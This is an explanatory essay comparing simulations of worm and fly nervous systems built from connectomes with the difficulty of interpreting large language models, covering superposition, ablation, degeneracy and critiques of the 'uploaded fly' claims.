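# Why large modular neural networks remain hard to understand when simple networks can reproduce a small animal's behaviour

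## Small nervous systems, large networks and the comparison between them

A neural network is a collection of simple elements that pass signals to one another along connections. An animal's nervous system is one kind, and the artificial networks behind chatbots are another. Researchers have built simulated networks of a few hundred to about 140,000 units, some with the wiring of a real nervous system, that make a virtual worm or fly behave much like the animal. Nobody can yet explain how a large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, produces its answers, even though its developers can read every number inside it. This contrast could mean that something about large networks, perhaps the way their modules or sub-networks interact, puts them beyond human explanation. Whether that follows depends on the details of both kinds of network, and on whether reproducing an animal's behaviour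 is comparable to explaining how a network works.

### Neurons and wiring diagrams

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends signals on. Most of these signals cross chemical synapses, tiny gaps where one neuron releases a substance that makes the next neuron more likely to become active (excitation) or less likely (inhibition). Some neurons also share gap junctions, channels that let electrical current flow directly between them.

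A connectome is a map of a nervous system's neurons and the connections between them. To make one, researchers cut the tissue into very thin slices, photograph each slice under an electron microscope and trace every cell from image to image. The oldest is that of *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. Sydney Brenner's group began slicing and photographing worms in the 1970s and published a nearly complete map in 1986, as Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* recounts. The adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* reports 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 gap junctions between them.

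The fruit fly took much longer. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses in the brain of one adult female. Software did the first tracing, and people spent around 33 person-years correcting it. The synapse count is still too low because the team could match the receiving end to a traced neuron for only about 45% of the brain's roughly 130 million synapses. A newer map of a male fly covers the nerve cord (roughly, the insect's spinal cord) as well as the brain. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025) reports 166,691 neurons in this map, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* reports 125 million connections.

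These maps record which neuron contacts which, and at how many points, but they leave out much of what is needed to run the network. In *Connectomes* (2026), Kyllmann and Keesey list what is missing: how strongly each synapse acts, how excitable each cell is, how connections change with experience, and what chemical state the brain is in. The fly brain map also lacks gap junctions, because the images were not sharp enough to show them. Modellers partly guess whether a neuron excites or inhibits the cells it contacts. They infer this from the substance the neuron probably releases, but in flies one such substance, glutamate, can do either, depending on the receiving cell. Simulations usually estimate the strength of a connection from its number of synapses, assuming that ten act twice as strongly as five.

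The chemicals around a neuron can change what it does, even when the wiring stays the same. Crabs and lobsters have a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives two rhythms in the stomach, one for squeezing food along and one for grinding it. Scientific American describes work by Eve Marder and others in which certain substances in the surrounding fluid cause a neuron to leave one rhythm and join the other.

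Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how well the worm's wiring diagram predicts the flow of signals. They used light to activate single neurons in 113 worms and watched the other neurons in the head for a response, covering 23,433 pairs. They then simulated the same experiment using the wiring diagram, with gene expression used to estimate whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory. Pairs with a large predicted response did tend to have larger measured ones, but overall the agreement was poor, even when the researchers chose the connection strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements. Part of the explanation is that worm neurons also release molecules that drift through the fluid to cells they have no wired connection to. In mutant worms with a defect in this kind of release, the wiring diagram predicted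 responses somewhat better. The worms could not move during the recordings, and crawling worms might give different results, but it is hard to see why the wiring diagram would predict those well.

Researchers can infer some of what a connectome leaves out. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled 45,669 neurons in the pathways that fruit flies use to see motion, with about 1.5 million connections. The team assumed that all neurons of a type behave alike, which left 734 unknown values: a resting voltage and a response speed for each cell type, and the strength of a single synapse for each pair of connected types. They then adjusted those values until the model could detect motion in video, without using any recordings from flies. For all 32 cell types where the answer was already known from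 experiments, the ten best versions taken together correctly predicted whether the cell responds more strongly to brightening or dimming light. With the same wiring but random values, the model was poor at predicting which cells respond to which direction of motion. The wiring and knowledge of the circuit's function therefore both helped a great deal. *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* reaches a compatible theoretical result, that a connectome alone often doesn't determine how a network's activity unfolds, but a connectome combined with recordings from a small subset of the neurons can.

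How much the worm's map has explained is a matter of dispute among the people who know it best. At a debate at Columbia University, the neuroscientist Anthony Movshon said that the connectome "by itself has not explained anything". Cornelia Bargmann, who has studied the worm for decades, replied that much of what biologists know about its rapid behaviours came through the map, which they consult before every experiment. Both can be right. Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, notes that after almost 40 years with a wiring diagram, the functions of 26 of the worm's 46 classes of interneuron remain largely unknown. (Interneurons are the cells between the sensors and the muscles.)

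### Artificial units, weights and training

An artificial network keeps the outline of this arrangement but drops most of the biology. Its basic element, the unit, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results (usually with a constant), and applies a simple function to the total, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. With weights of 2 and −1 and no constant, a unit using this function outputs 1 when its inputs are 1 and 1, and 0 when they are 0 and 1. This output is the unit's activation. Activations change with the input, but the weights are fixed after training. A layer is a group of units that operate in parallel, and in a simple network each layer takes its input from the previous one.

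The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and no person chooses their values. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how training sets them in language models. The parameters start out random. The model gets a snippet of text and predicts the next word, and a separate algorithm then nudges every parameter in the direction that would have made the right answer slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need to design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

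Large language models have billions of parameters, sometimes trillions. Most parameters are connection strengths, so they are better compared with a brain's connections than with its neurons. Dorkenwald and colleagues found about 2.7 million connections in the fly brain, excluding links of fewer than five synapses, which may be errors. A language model with 100 billion parameters has some 37,000 times as many. The comparison is rough, because a real neuron can do more than a unit in an artificial network. Some large fly neurons have compartments that work partly on their own, and Dorkenwald and colleagues suggest that these compartments, rather than whole cells, should perhaps count as the elements of the map.

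Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, often several thousand. This list starts a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer reads the sum, calculates something from it and adds the result back in. A typical layer does this in two steps. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the sum at "it" can pick up something from the noun that "it" refers to. The second passes the sum at each token through a block of ordinary units (in some models, through a few of many such blocks, called experts). After the last layer, the model converts the final sum into a score for every possible next token. Because all layers read from and add to the running sum, layer 40 can use what layer 3 added, unless something in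 between has cancelled it. A diagram of the architecture therefore shows rather little about which parts work together.

A researcher studying an artificial neural network is in almost the opposite position to a biologist. The strength and sign of every connection are stored in a file, and the researcher can record every activation for any input. Quanta Magazine likens this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on each neuron, but adds that the numbers still do not amount to an explanation.

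### Ablation, features and superposition

The oldest way to find out what a part does is ablation, which means removing the part and seeing what goes wrong. In the 1980s Martin Chalfie, working in Brenner's laboratory, used the worm's wiring diagram to predict which interneurons drive it forwards and which drive it backwards, then confirmed the predictions by destroying those cells with a laser. Ablation is easier in an artificial network, because setting a unit's activation to zero is enough, and it is reversible. But it can mislead, because researchers have found language models in which several groups of components do the same job, so removing one group changes little. They have also seen other components change their behaviour and take over the work of a part they had switched off.

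It is also hard to decide which parts to remove, because many single units, the obvious candidates, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues point out that researchers have found this in both biological and artificial neurons. Much current work therefore looks for features instead. A feature is a direction in a network's activity that stands for something a person can name, such as French text or a mention of a bridge. The direction is geometrical. If a network had only two units, their activations would be the coordinates of a point on a plane, and a feature would be an arrow on that plane, which could run along one unit's axis but would not have to.

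Once features can be arrows at any angle, a layer can hold more features than it has units. This is superposition, and it is one leading explanation of polysemantic units. A small example shows how it works. Suppose that a layer has two units and has to store three features, A, B and C, each of them either present (1) or absent (0). Give them three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

- A = (1, 0)
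- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number in each pair is the activation of unit 1 and the second is that of unit 2. The network stores a set of features by adding their arrows. It reads a feature back by multiplying each unit's activation by the matching number in that feature's arrow, adding the two products, and replacing the sum with zero if it is negative.

If only A is present, the activity is (1, 0). The reading for A is 1, and the readings for B and C are both −0.5, which become 0. All three results are correct, and by symmetry the same is true when only B or only C is present. Two units can therefore represent three features without error, provided that only one feature is present at a time.

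When A and B are present together, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. Each feature reduces the other's reading to half its true value, an effect researchers call interference. The interference is worse when all three features are present, because the arrows cancel and the activity is (0, 0), the same as when none are present.

Whether representing a third feature is worth the added errors depends on how rare the features are. If each of the three is present in one input in a hundred, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only about 3 inputs in 10,000, so the third feature adds very few errors. If each is present half the time, two or more occur together in half of all inputs. Text contains many features that are rare but matter a great deal when present, which is part of the reason to expect superposition in language models.

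In the same example, ablating unit 2 (switching it off) leaves A unchanged but turns both B and C into (−0.5, 0), so they can no longer be told apart. Unit 2 carries only the difference between B and C, and unit 1 helps store all three features, but an experimenter who saw this result might reasonably report that unit 2 is responsible for B and C.

### Reproducing and understanding

Reproducing a system's behaviour means making a model whose outputs match the system's over a stated range of situations. Understanding the system means, roughly, knowing its mechanism: what the parts are, what each does, and how their interactions produce the behaviour. Both standards can apply to a worm or fly and to a language model, which gives four questions.

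| | Small nervous system | Large artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing | Can a model match what the animal does, and in how many situations? | Can a second network match the first one's outputs? |
| Understanding | Can anyone say how the animal's neurons together produce its behaviour? | Can anyone say how the network's parts together produce its outputs? |

A large artificial network is easy to reproduce. Anyone who has the file of weights can copy it without knowing what any unit does. The copy will give the same next-token scores as the original for every input, including inputs nobody has tried, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. A worm has no such file to copy, so a good simulation of one is an achievement.

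The usual comparison changes both the size of the system and the standard applied to it, since it judges small systems by whether their behaviour can be reproduced and large ones by whether they are understood. It also compares an animal with a machine, though using small artificial networks can avoid that problem. To show that size makes networks hard to understand, researchers need to assess how well both small and large systems are understood.

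The contrast can even reverse under a different standard for reproducing an animal's behaviour. *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me*, an essay by a former worm researcher, starts by observing that chatbots are already useful at work, while "nobody can build an algorithm that works like a worm". The standard here is a worm that learns, sleeps, remembers what made it sick and invents new behaviours, which requires much more than simulating realistic crawling.

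## What it takes to reproduce an animal's behaviour

Simulating a worm's crawl is very different from simulating everything a worm does, so it helps to distinguish five standards that a simulation can meet.

The easiest way to reproduce an animal's behaviour is to match one movement pattern, such as the order in which a walking fly lifts its six legs. It is harder to reproduce behaviour in a closed loop, where the simulated nervous system moves a simulated body, the movement changes what the body senses, and those signals go back into the nervous system. An animation of a walking fly has no loop, so its legs would go through the same motions after it hit a wall. A simulation could also cover the animal's whole repertoire, which for a fly includes feeding, grooming, escape, courtship and learning. Another standard is responding correctly to new disturbances. To test this, an experimenter does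 something that the model was never fitted to, such as silencing a neuron, and checks whether the model changes in the same way as the animal. The remaining standard is matching internal activity, so that each simulated neuron is active when the real one is. This goes beyond behaviour, but it is necessary for learning about a brain from its simulation.

A model doesn't have to meet these standards in order. The fly vision model by Lappalainen and colleagues, for example, predicted how particular neurons respond even though it had no body. New disturbances are probably the most informative test of behaviour, because builders can adjust a model to match only the recordings they already have.

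### Predicting feeding and grooming from the wiring

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a simulation of the whole adult fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons. Each model neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. Incoming signals push its voltage up or down, and the voltage drifts back towards a resting value when nothing arrives. If the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and resets. Two signals arriving close together can therefore make a neuron fire when the same signals further apart would not. Shiu and colleagues estimated the strengths and signs of the connections from the wiring map in the usual way and fixed the remaining settings in advance, so they did not tune the model to behave like a fly.

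*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and that experiments confirmed most of the predictions. In the feeding simulation, activity in the sugar-sensing neurons causes MN9 to fire, a motor neuron that helps push out the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. Activity in the bitter-sensing neurons suppresses this response, as it does in the animal.

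Shiu's model has no body, so its output can't affect its sensory input. It predicts the effects of new disturbances well, at least for these two behaviours. Correctly predicting what happens when someone activates a particular neuron is better evidence that the wiring matters than a realistic video would be.

### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released such a video. A virtual fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off itself, walks on and starts to eat. The company had combined Shiu's brain model with NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of the fly's body with 87 joints. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the loop between the two. When dust lands on the fly, it runs like this:

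1. The program activates the neurons in the brain model that sense touch on the antennae.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and spikes spread through the wiring.
3. The program reads a few hand-picked descending neurons, which in a real fly carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. Activity in the ones associated with cleaning the antennae becomes a command to groom. Two others, DNa01 and DNa02, control steering, and oDN1 controls forward speed.
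4. A controller trained in advance to imitate real flies turns the command into movements of the joints. The simulated body moves for 15 milliseconds, its senses change, and the loop starts again.

The brain model doesn't compute how to move the legs. In a real fly the nerve cord does this, and Eon's fly doesn't have one. Eon compares its approach to predicting where a car will go from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict where the fly goes. But the most lifelike thing in the video is the way the fly walks, which comes from the part of the system that corresponds to the engine.

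Eon acknowledges this and other limits. It uses only a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, and it partly chose by hand how much a given firing rate should turn the body. The 15-millisecond step may be too long for some behaviours, and hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing. Eon also passed activity from Lappalainen's vision model into the brain, but calls this input somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does. The company warns against treating the demonstration as proof that wiring alone can produce everything a fly does.

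The announcement two days earlier, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), made much bolder claims. It called the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy", and credited this only to the connections, their strengths, their signs and the simple neuron model. It left out the trained controllers, which do the walking. It also gave no method for the 91% figure, so readers can't tell which behaviours Eon counted or what it compared them with. Andregg did acknowledge that the fly cannot form long-term memories, and that Eon could not trace the real motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body that the brain came from.

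After neuroscientists objected to the word "uploaded", Andregg told The Verge that uploading has different levels. On this view, a simulation with some of an animal's wiring is a partial upload. But Shiu's brain model would already have qualified in 2024, and people would learn very little from the word about how much of a fly Eon had reproduced. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu conceded that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

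Eon's fly behaves in a closed loop and shows a few of a real fly's behaviours. Escape isn't yet one of them, although simulated looming objects activate the right escape neurons in the brain model. Eon's post includes no test of the embodied fly against new disturbances and no comparison of its internal activity with a real fly's. Srinivas Turaga, who leads a research group at Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might generate a walking fly. A few lines of code that triggered grooming when there was dust and feeding when there was sugar might also produce a similar video.

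Turaga's own laboratory had already shown that a trained artificial network can control the body of a virtual fly. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes how the fly walks and flies along complicated paths and uses its eyes to steer in flight. The network was trained to mimic the movements of real flies.

### A larva built in layers

Some simulations deliberately leave out most of the nervous system. *A behavioral architecture for realistic simulations of Drosophila larva locomotion and foraging* (Sakagiannis, Jürgensen and Nawrot, 2026) describes a virtual fly larva built from three layers, in which each higher layer can adjust the one below through a few signals.

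The bottom layer moves the body using one oscillator for crawling and a slower one for bending from side to side. Real larvae crawl at about 1.4 strides per second. The crawling oscillator suppresses bending during most of each stride, a pattern seen in recordings of 100 larvae. The larva also stops now and then, and the model draws the lengths of its runs and pauses at random from distributions fitted to those recordings. The middle layer uses smell to adjust the bending, so that the larva tends to turn towards an attractive odour. The top layer simulates the mushroom body, the part of an insect's brain that learns about odours. After training with an odour and sugar, this layer produces a single number for how attractive that odour has become.

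Over the first 40 seconds, 200 virtual larvae spread out from the centre of a dish much as 200 real ones did, and they varied from one another by similar amounts. Some of this agreement is expected, because the team had fitted the bottom layer to recordings of larvae exploring. The team then kept those settings fixed and added an odour. The virtual larvae moved towards a distant source and hovered around a nearby one, as real larvae do. This is a modest test in a new situation, and the team claims only a qualitative match. In a separate test, virtual larvae preferred an odour more strongly the more often it had come with sugar, until the effect levelled off, as it does in real larvae.

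The simulated larva runs in a closed loop in the odour experiments and covers more of its animal's repertoire than a single gait, though not feeding or escape. It mostly isn't designed to match internal activity, since its two oscillators summarise what many neurons and muscles do together. The model's layers have some biological support, because real larvae continue to explore after researchers remove their brains. Unlike the builders of a trained controller, Sakagiannis and colleagues know what every part of their simulation does because they put it there. How much of that understanding applies to the real larva depends on whether its neurons divide up the work in the same way.

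### The digital sphinx

Worm researchers have also built closed-loop simulations. Zhao and colleagues (2024) combined simulations of the worm's brain, body and surroundings in *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions*. *From small brains to smart machines*, a 2026 review, describes a worm simulation with the same three components. That simulation includes the shapes of the neurons, the arrangement of the muscle fibres, and how neural activity leads to muscle contraction and then movement. The review suggests that such a model could replace some time-consuming experiments on live worms. To do so, the model would have to crawl realistically and also respond correctly to disturbances that its builders had not used to fit it.

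Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* that realistic movement proves little. They connected a worm's nervous system to a fly's body. They started the project in December 2025 and rushed out a first version after Eon's video appeared. The journal eLife published the paper with reviews in August 2026.

The sphinx's brain is a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons. The team estimated connection strengths from synapse counts, as in Zhao's model. Nothing in this network changed during training. The fly's body has 148 sensors that measure the angles of the legs and body and how quickly they are changing. The team fed these readings to the worm's 82 sensory neurons by random projection, so each neuron received its own random mixture of the readings, regardless of whether it would detect touch or a chemical in a real worm.

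The only part that learned was a decoder, a separate artificial network between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs. It compresses the activity of the motor neurons into 16 numbers, then converts these into forces for the 42 actuators that move the six legs. The team trained it by deep reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and gradually adopts those that earn a higher score. The score depended on how closely the joints followed recordings of real flies walking.

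The sphinx walked like a fly, with realistic joint angles and leg coordination. But worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons to control its legs than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues call the model "scientifically meaningless" and say it provides no insight into either animal.

The sphinx successfully matches one movement pattern in a closed loop, but it can't match internal activity even in principle, because there is no correct way for a worm's neuron to behave while a fly is walking. Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour (neuroscientists call this degeneracy), and the sphinx is an extreme case. Realistic walking is therefore weak evidence that the wiring inside a model is right, especially if a trained network sits between the wiring and the legs.

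### Would a random network have done as well?

Brunton and colleagues go further and say a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's, since all the learning happened in the decoder. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. One of the three reviewers of *The digital sphinx* asked them to repeat the training with a random network, a shuffled version of the worm's wiring, or some simpler system in its place. Without such a control, the experiment shows that the wrong wiring can work, but not that the wiring is irrelevant.

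The other two reviewers pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, by bending from side to side. The worm's network might have contributed a real biological rhythm, which the decoder then converted into steps. One of them doubted that the model was meaningless in that case, and suspected that the result would be harder to repeat with a behaviour such as visual navigation, because many different circuits can produce a rhythm. The simulated worm neurons were highly rhythmic in the published recordings, but Brunton and colleagues attribute this to the leg sensors, which sent in a rhythmic signal at every step. The recordings therefore don't show whether the network can produce a rhythm of its own. Cutting off the sensor signals and seeing whether the rhythm continued would help to answer that.

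In *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing* (September 2026), Churchland, de Palma Aristides and colleagues did compare the worm's wiring with shuffled versions, though for a different purpose. They used 297 of the worm's neurons as a reservoir, a fixed network that turns incoming signals into complicated patterns of activity. In reservoir computing, researchers train only a simple readout of those patterns. The sphinx works in much the same way, but its decoder is a more powerful readout.

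The team fed random numbers into every neuron and measured, among other things, how well the readout could recover inputs from up to 30 steps earlier. Shuffling the worm's connections, its connection strengths or both raised the average scores. But the shuffled networks were also more sensitive to settings such as input strength, and their activity depended more on old inputs when the recent ones were identical. When the team gave every connection a strength of +1 or −1, shuffling the connections or signs lowered the scores instead.

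Even the higher scores may have little to do with the arrangement of the connections. Before each test, the team multiplied all the weights in a network by a constant to bring its spectral radius to a chosen value. The spectral radius is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the table of weights, and it roughly measures how strongly activity would persist or grow as it circulated. With a target of 0.95, a network that starts at 9.5 has every weight reduced to a tenth of its original size, while one that starts at 4.75 has them reduced to a fifth. Shuffling the real worm weights lowered the starting value, so the shuffled networks ended up with stronger connections than the original. Churchland and colleagues say their design cannot separate this effect from that of the wiring.

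These results make it more believable that a random network would have worked for the sphinx, since the worm's wiring has no general advantage as a source of patterns for a readout. They don't replace the missing control, because a network can be better at remembering random numbers and still be worse at walking. The reservoir had no body, no feedback from its own movements and no legs to coordinate, and its input went to all 297 neurons rather than to the sensory ones.

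In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) addressed the question about rhythm more directly. They simulated the leg circuits from the nerve cords of two male flies, with just over 10,000 neurons in each network, without training any connections. They sent a constant signal into two descending neurons that start forward walking. Earlier simulations had found a small circuit that turns this signal into a walking rhythm. They then repeated the simulation with 30 rewired versions of each network, some of which kept much more of the original structure than others.

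The circuits could produce rhythm without their original wiring. Nine of the 30 rewired versions of one fly's circuits were at least as rhythmic as the original, as were 14 of the 30 for the other fly. But walking also requires opposing muscles to alternate, so that a joint bends and then straightens. The team scored alternation by correlating the activity of the two groups of motor neurons at a joint and reversing the sign, so perfect alternation would score 1 and groups active together would score below 0. Averaged over 20 pairs, the real wiring scored 0.31 in one fly and 0.17 in the other, while the best rewired networks scored 0.14 and 0.08.

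These scores are low even for the real wiring, partly because pairs that were barely active counted as zero. Still, swapping inputs between opposing groups of motor neurons made the groups fire together, while swapping inputs within a group preserved most of the coordination. The reviewers were therefore right to suspect that rhythm is a special case. The sphinx also coordinated its legs, but its decoder had learned from recordings of coordinated walking, so the coordination could have come from the decoder.

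Comparing an animal's wiring with randomised wiring can also mislead. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, simulated the evolution of foraging agents whose brains had either a compressed version of the fly's wiring or a randomised one. The two groups' average success over the whole run did not differ detectably, and by the last test the agents with the fly's wiring were slightly behind. But the two standard ways of randomising sent over 10% of the smell neurons' output directly to the neurons that command movement, compared with 0.012% in the real wiring. A randomised network may do well because of these direct connections, so its success is weak evidence about whether the original arrangement is useful for a fly.

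### Testing more than the movement

One of the sphinx's reviewers also asked how anyone could have known that the model was meaningless if it had contained a fly's brain and sensible connections to the body. Experiments by Minnick and colleagues partly answer this. They used the settings of Shiu's model to simulate 172,433 neurons from a map of one female fly's brain and nerve cord, and placed the network in the NeuroMechFly body. They didn't train the network or its connections to the body. One fixed rule turns odours and approaching objects into sensory neuron activity. Another turns leg motor neuron activity into steps, with turns that also depend on DNa02 and mushroom body output. As in Eon's fly, the details of the gait come from outside the network.

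The virtual flies searched for 32 odour sources in nine arenas with walls in the way, and reached 95% of the sources on average. Shuffling the wiring while preserving the number and signs of each neuron's connections reduced this to 18%. When the original leg commands were replayed with the senses switched off, the flies reached only 2%, so they needed sensory feedback. The drop after shuffling is much better evidence that a fly's wiring matters than a realistic gait is, although Park's result is a reason to be careful about what exactly the shuffling destroyed.

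Matching the fly's neural activity was harder. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, the mushroom body neurons that represent smells. In the network with its original settings, each of two odours activated 68% of them, and the most active cells were almost the same for both. The team had to reduce one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength to bring the activity into a realistic range.

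Minnick and colleagues also activated pathways whose function biologists already know, using success criteria they had written beforehand. Seven of the 15 pathways met them fully. One failure involved the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump. Its signal did not reach the jump muscle's motor neuron because the wiring map leaves out the gap junction that connects the two in the animal. When the team added a substitute connection by hand, the signal got through.

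Some results that counted as successes would produce the wrong movement in a simulated body. Activating DNa02 on one side makes a real fly turn towards that side. In the model, it increased the drive to the legs on that side, which met the team's criterion. But in the simulated body, a stronger drive on one side turns the fly the other way. When the team added random background activity to every neuron, activating DNa02 instead reduced the drive on its own side. That would turn the fly in the correct direction, but the effect fell just short of the threshold the team had set in advance.

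## Why the same behaviour can come from different mechanisms

Degeneracy, as in the digital sphinx, means that different mechanisms produce the same behaviour, while redundancy means having spare copies of one mechanism. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* illustrates the difference with boats. A boat with two engines is redundant, and a boat with sails and oars is degenerate. Either can keep moving if one part fails, but bad fuel would stop both engines, whereas a lack of wind would stop only the sails. *Networked buffering* describes degenerate parts as working alike in some conditions and not in others.

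Degeneracy is also different from measurement noise. Better measurements will reduce differences between animals that come from an imprecise electrode, but will confirm differences in how the animals work. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, point out that researchers implicitly treat all such differences as noise when they follow common laboratory habits, such as averaging across animals.

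### Two networks with the same answers

Suppose that a network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Write r(z) = max(0, z) for the function that replaces negative totals with zero. Here are two networks that do the job, each with two units:

- Network 1: r(x1 + x2) − 2r(x1 + x2 − 1)
- Network 2: r(x1 − x2) + r(x2 − x1)

Network 1 counts the ones, and its second unit cancels the total when the count reaches two. Network 2 instead measures how far apart the inputs are, using one unit for when x1 is larger and another for when x2 is larger. When both inputs are 1, Network 1 gives r(2) − 2r(1) = 2 − 2 = 0, and Network 2 gives r(0) + r(0) = 0.

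| Inputs | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 1, second unit off | Network 2, second unit off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2, 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Someone who saw only the outputs for the four pairs of bits could never tell these networks apart. They would have to try an input outside the matched range, such as 2 and 0, or intervene on the network. For example, switching off the second unit makes Network 1 fail when both inputs are 1, but makes Network 2 fail when only x2 is 1.

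The same example shows how averaging can go wrong. A researcher who mistook the two networks for noisy readings of a single design might average their matching weights and constants, which gives r(x1) − 0.5r(x2 − 0.5). This outputs −0.25 for the inputs 0 and 1, and 0.75 for 1 and 1. Both answers are wrong, although both original networks were always right. *Brain’s Best Kept Secret* describes a similar problem in animal experiments. A drug that blocks one type of electrical current might weaken a rhythm on average, but its effect in any one animal depends on the rest of that animal's circuit.

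### Twenty million lobster circuits

Prinz and colleagues studied the pyloric rhythm, one of the two stomach rhythms of crabs and lobsters. A pacemaker group of neurons fires a burst and inhibits two other kinds of neuron, LP and PY. LP and then PY fire bursts as they rebound from the inhibition. The team reduced this circuit to three model neurons, one for each kind, with seven inhibitory synapses.

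They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to strong enough to control the receiving cell's voltage almost completely, which makes 135,000 combinations. They also used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which can be combined in 150 ways. Multiplying the two gives 20,250,000 circuits, and the team simulated all of them.

About 4 million circuits, or 20%, fired in the right order. The team then applied a much stricter standard. They measured 15 features of the real rhythm, such as burst length and the gaps between bursts, in recordings from 99 lobsters, and required a circuit to fall within two standard deviations of the lobster average on every feature. Of all the circuits, 452,516 (2.2%) met this standard.

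The circuits that passed included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength the team had tried. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always weak or absent. In one pair of circuits with nearly identical activity, every property the team compared differed at least threefold. Prinz and colleagues also picked three circuits and, for each, looked only at others within 10% of it on all 15 features. Most synapses still varied over the whole range.

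The settings still matter. Nearly 98% of the circuits failed, and the speed of the rhythm depended largely on which pacemaker a circuit had. A synapse can have almost any strength only if other parts of the circuit have values that compensate for it.

Even if many settings would work, real lobsters may use only a few of them. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, in *Models wagging the dog*, questioned both the conclusion that real circuits vary this much and the use of a database of models to find out. The conclusion has some support from earlier measurements, cited by Prinz and colleagues, in which the density of some electrical currents in the same identified neurons varied severalfold between animals. These measurements show that the parts vary, but not that they vary as widely as in the simulations.

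Experimenters can expose such hidden differences in the same way as with the two small networks. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives the example of injecting current into a rhythmic circuit. The resulting shift in the rhythm's timing reveals how strongly particular neurons are connected.

### How much a connectome narrows the choice

Most of the lobster circuits had the same connections with different strengths, so knowing the wiring would not have distinguished them. The fly vision model by Lappalainen and colleagues also included relative connection strengths, taken from synapse counts. But when the team trained 50 versions with the same wiring on the same task, the versions did not all develop the same mechanism.

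The clearest example is T4c, a type of neuron that responds in real flies to bright edges moving upwards. T4c preferred upward motion in one group of models, preferred downward motion in another, and had no preferred direction in a third. The groups' average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the worst group's error was only about 1% higher than the best group's. Lappalainen and colleagues traced the reversed preference to Mi4 and Mi9, two cell types that inhibit T4c. Mi4 responds to brightening and Mi9 to dimming in the fly and in the models where T4c prefers upward motion, but these responses are swapped in the models where it prefers downward motion.

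An experimenter who didn't know any of this could identify the right group of models by recording from T4c alone, because the wiring and the task had already narrowed the possibilities to a few groups. Keeping only the models in which T4c has the right direction preference also gives the right answer for Mi4 and Mi9.

Knowing a network's wiring narrows down its possible mechanisms more when the connections are sparse. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits and treated each one as a brain with a known connectome. They then trained a second network using the same connections but no information about their strengths. The median correlation between the activity of matching units was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when 80% did. Adding even a noisy estimate of the connection strengths raised the correlation above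 0.9 in every case. Real nervous systems are sparsely connected, which helps to explain why the fly model did so well.

In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) asked how many neurons a researcher would need to record to predict the activity of the rest. They used one simulated network in place of a brain and gave a second network its wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how sensitive each is to its input. They trained the second network to match the activity of some neurons in the first, then checked its predictions for the others. They tested several networks this way, including two based on fly connectomes, for the circuit that moves a larva's muscles and the one that tracks an adult's heading.

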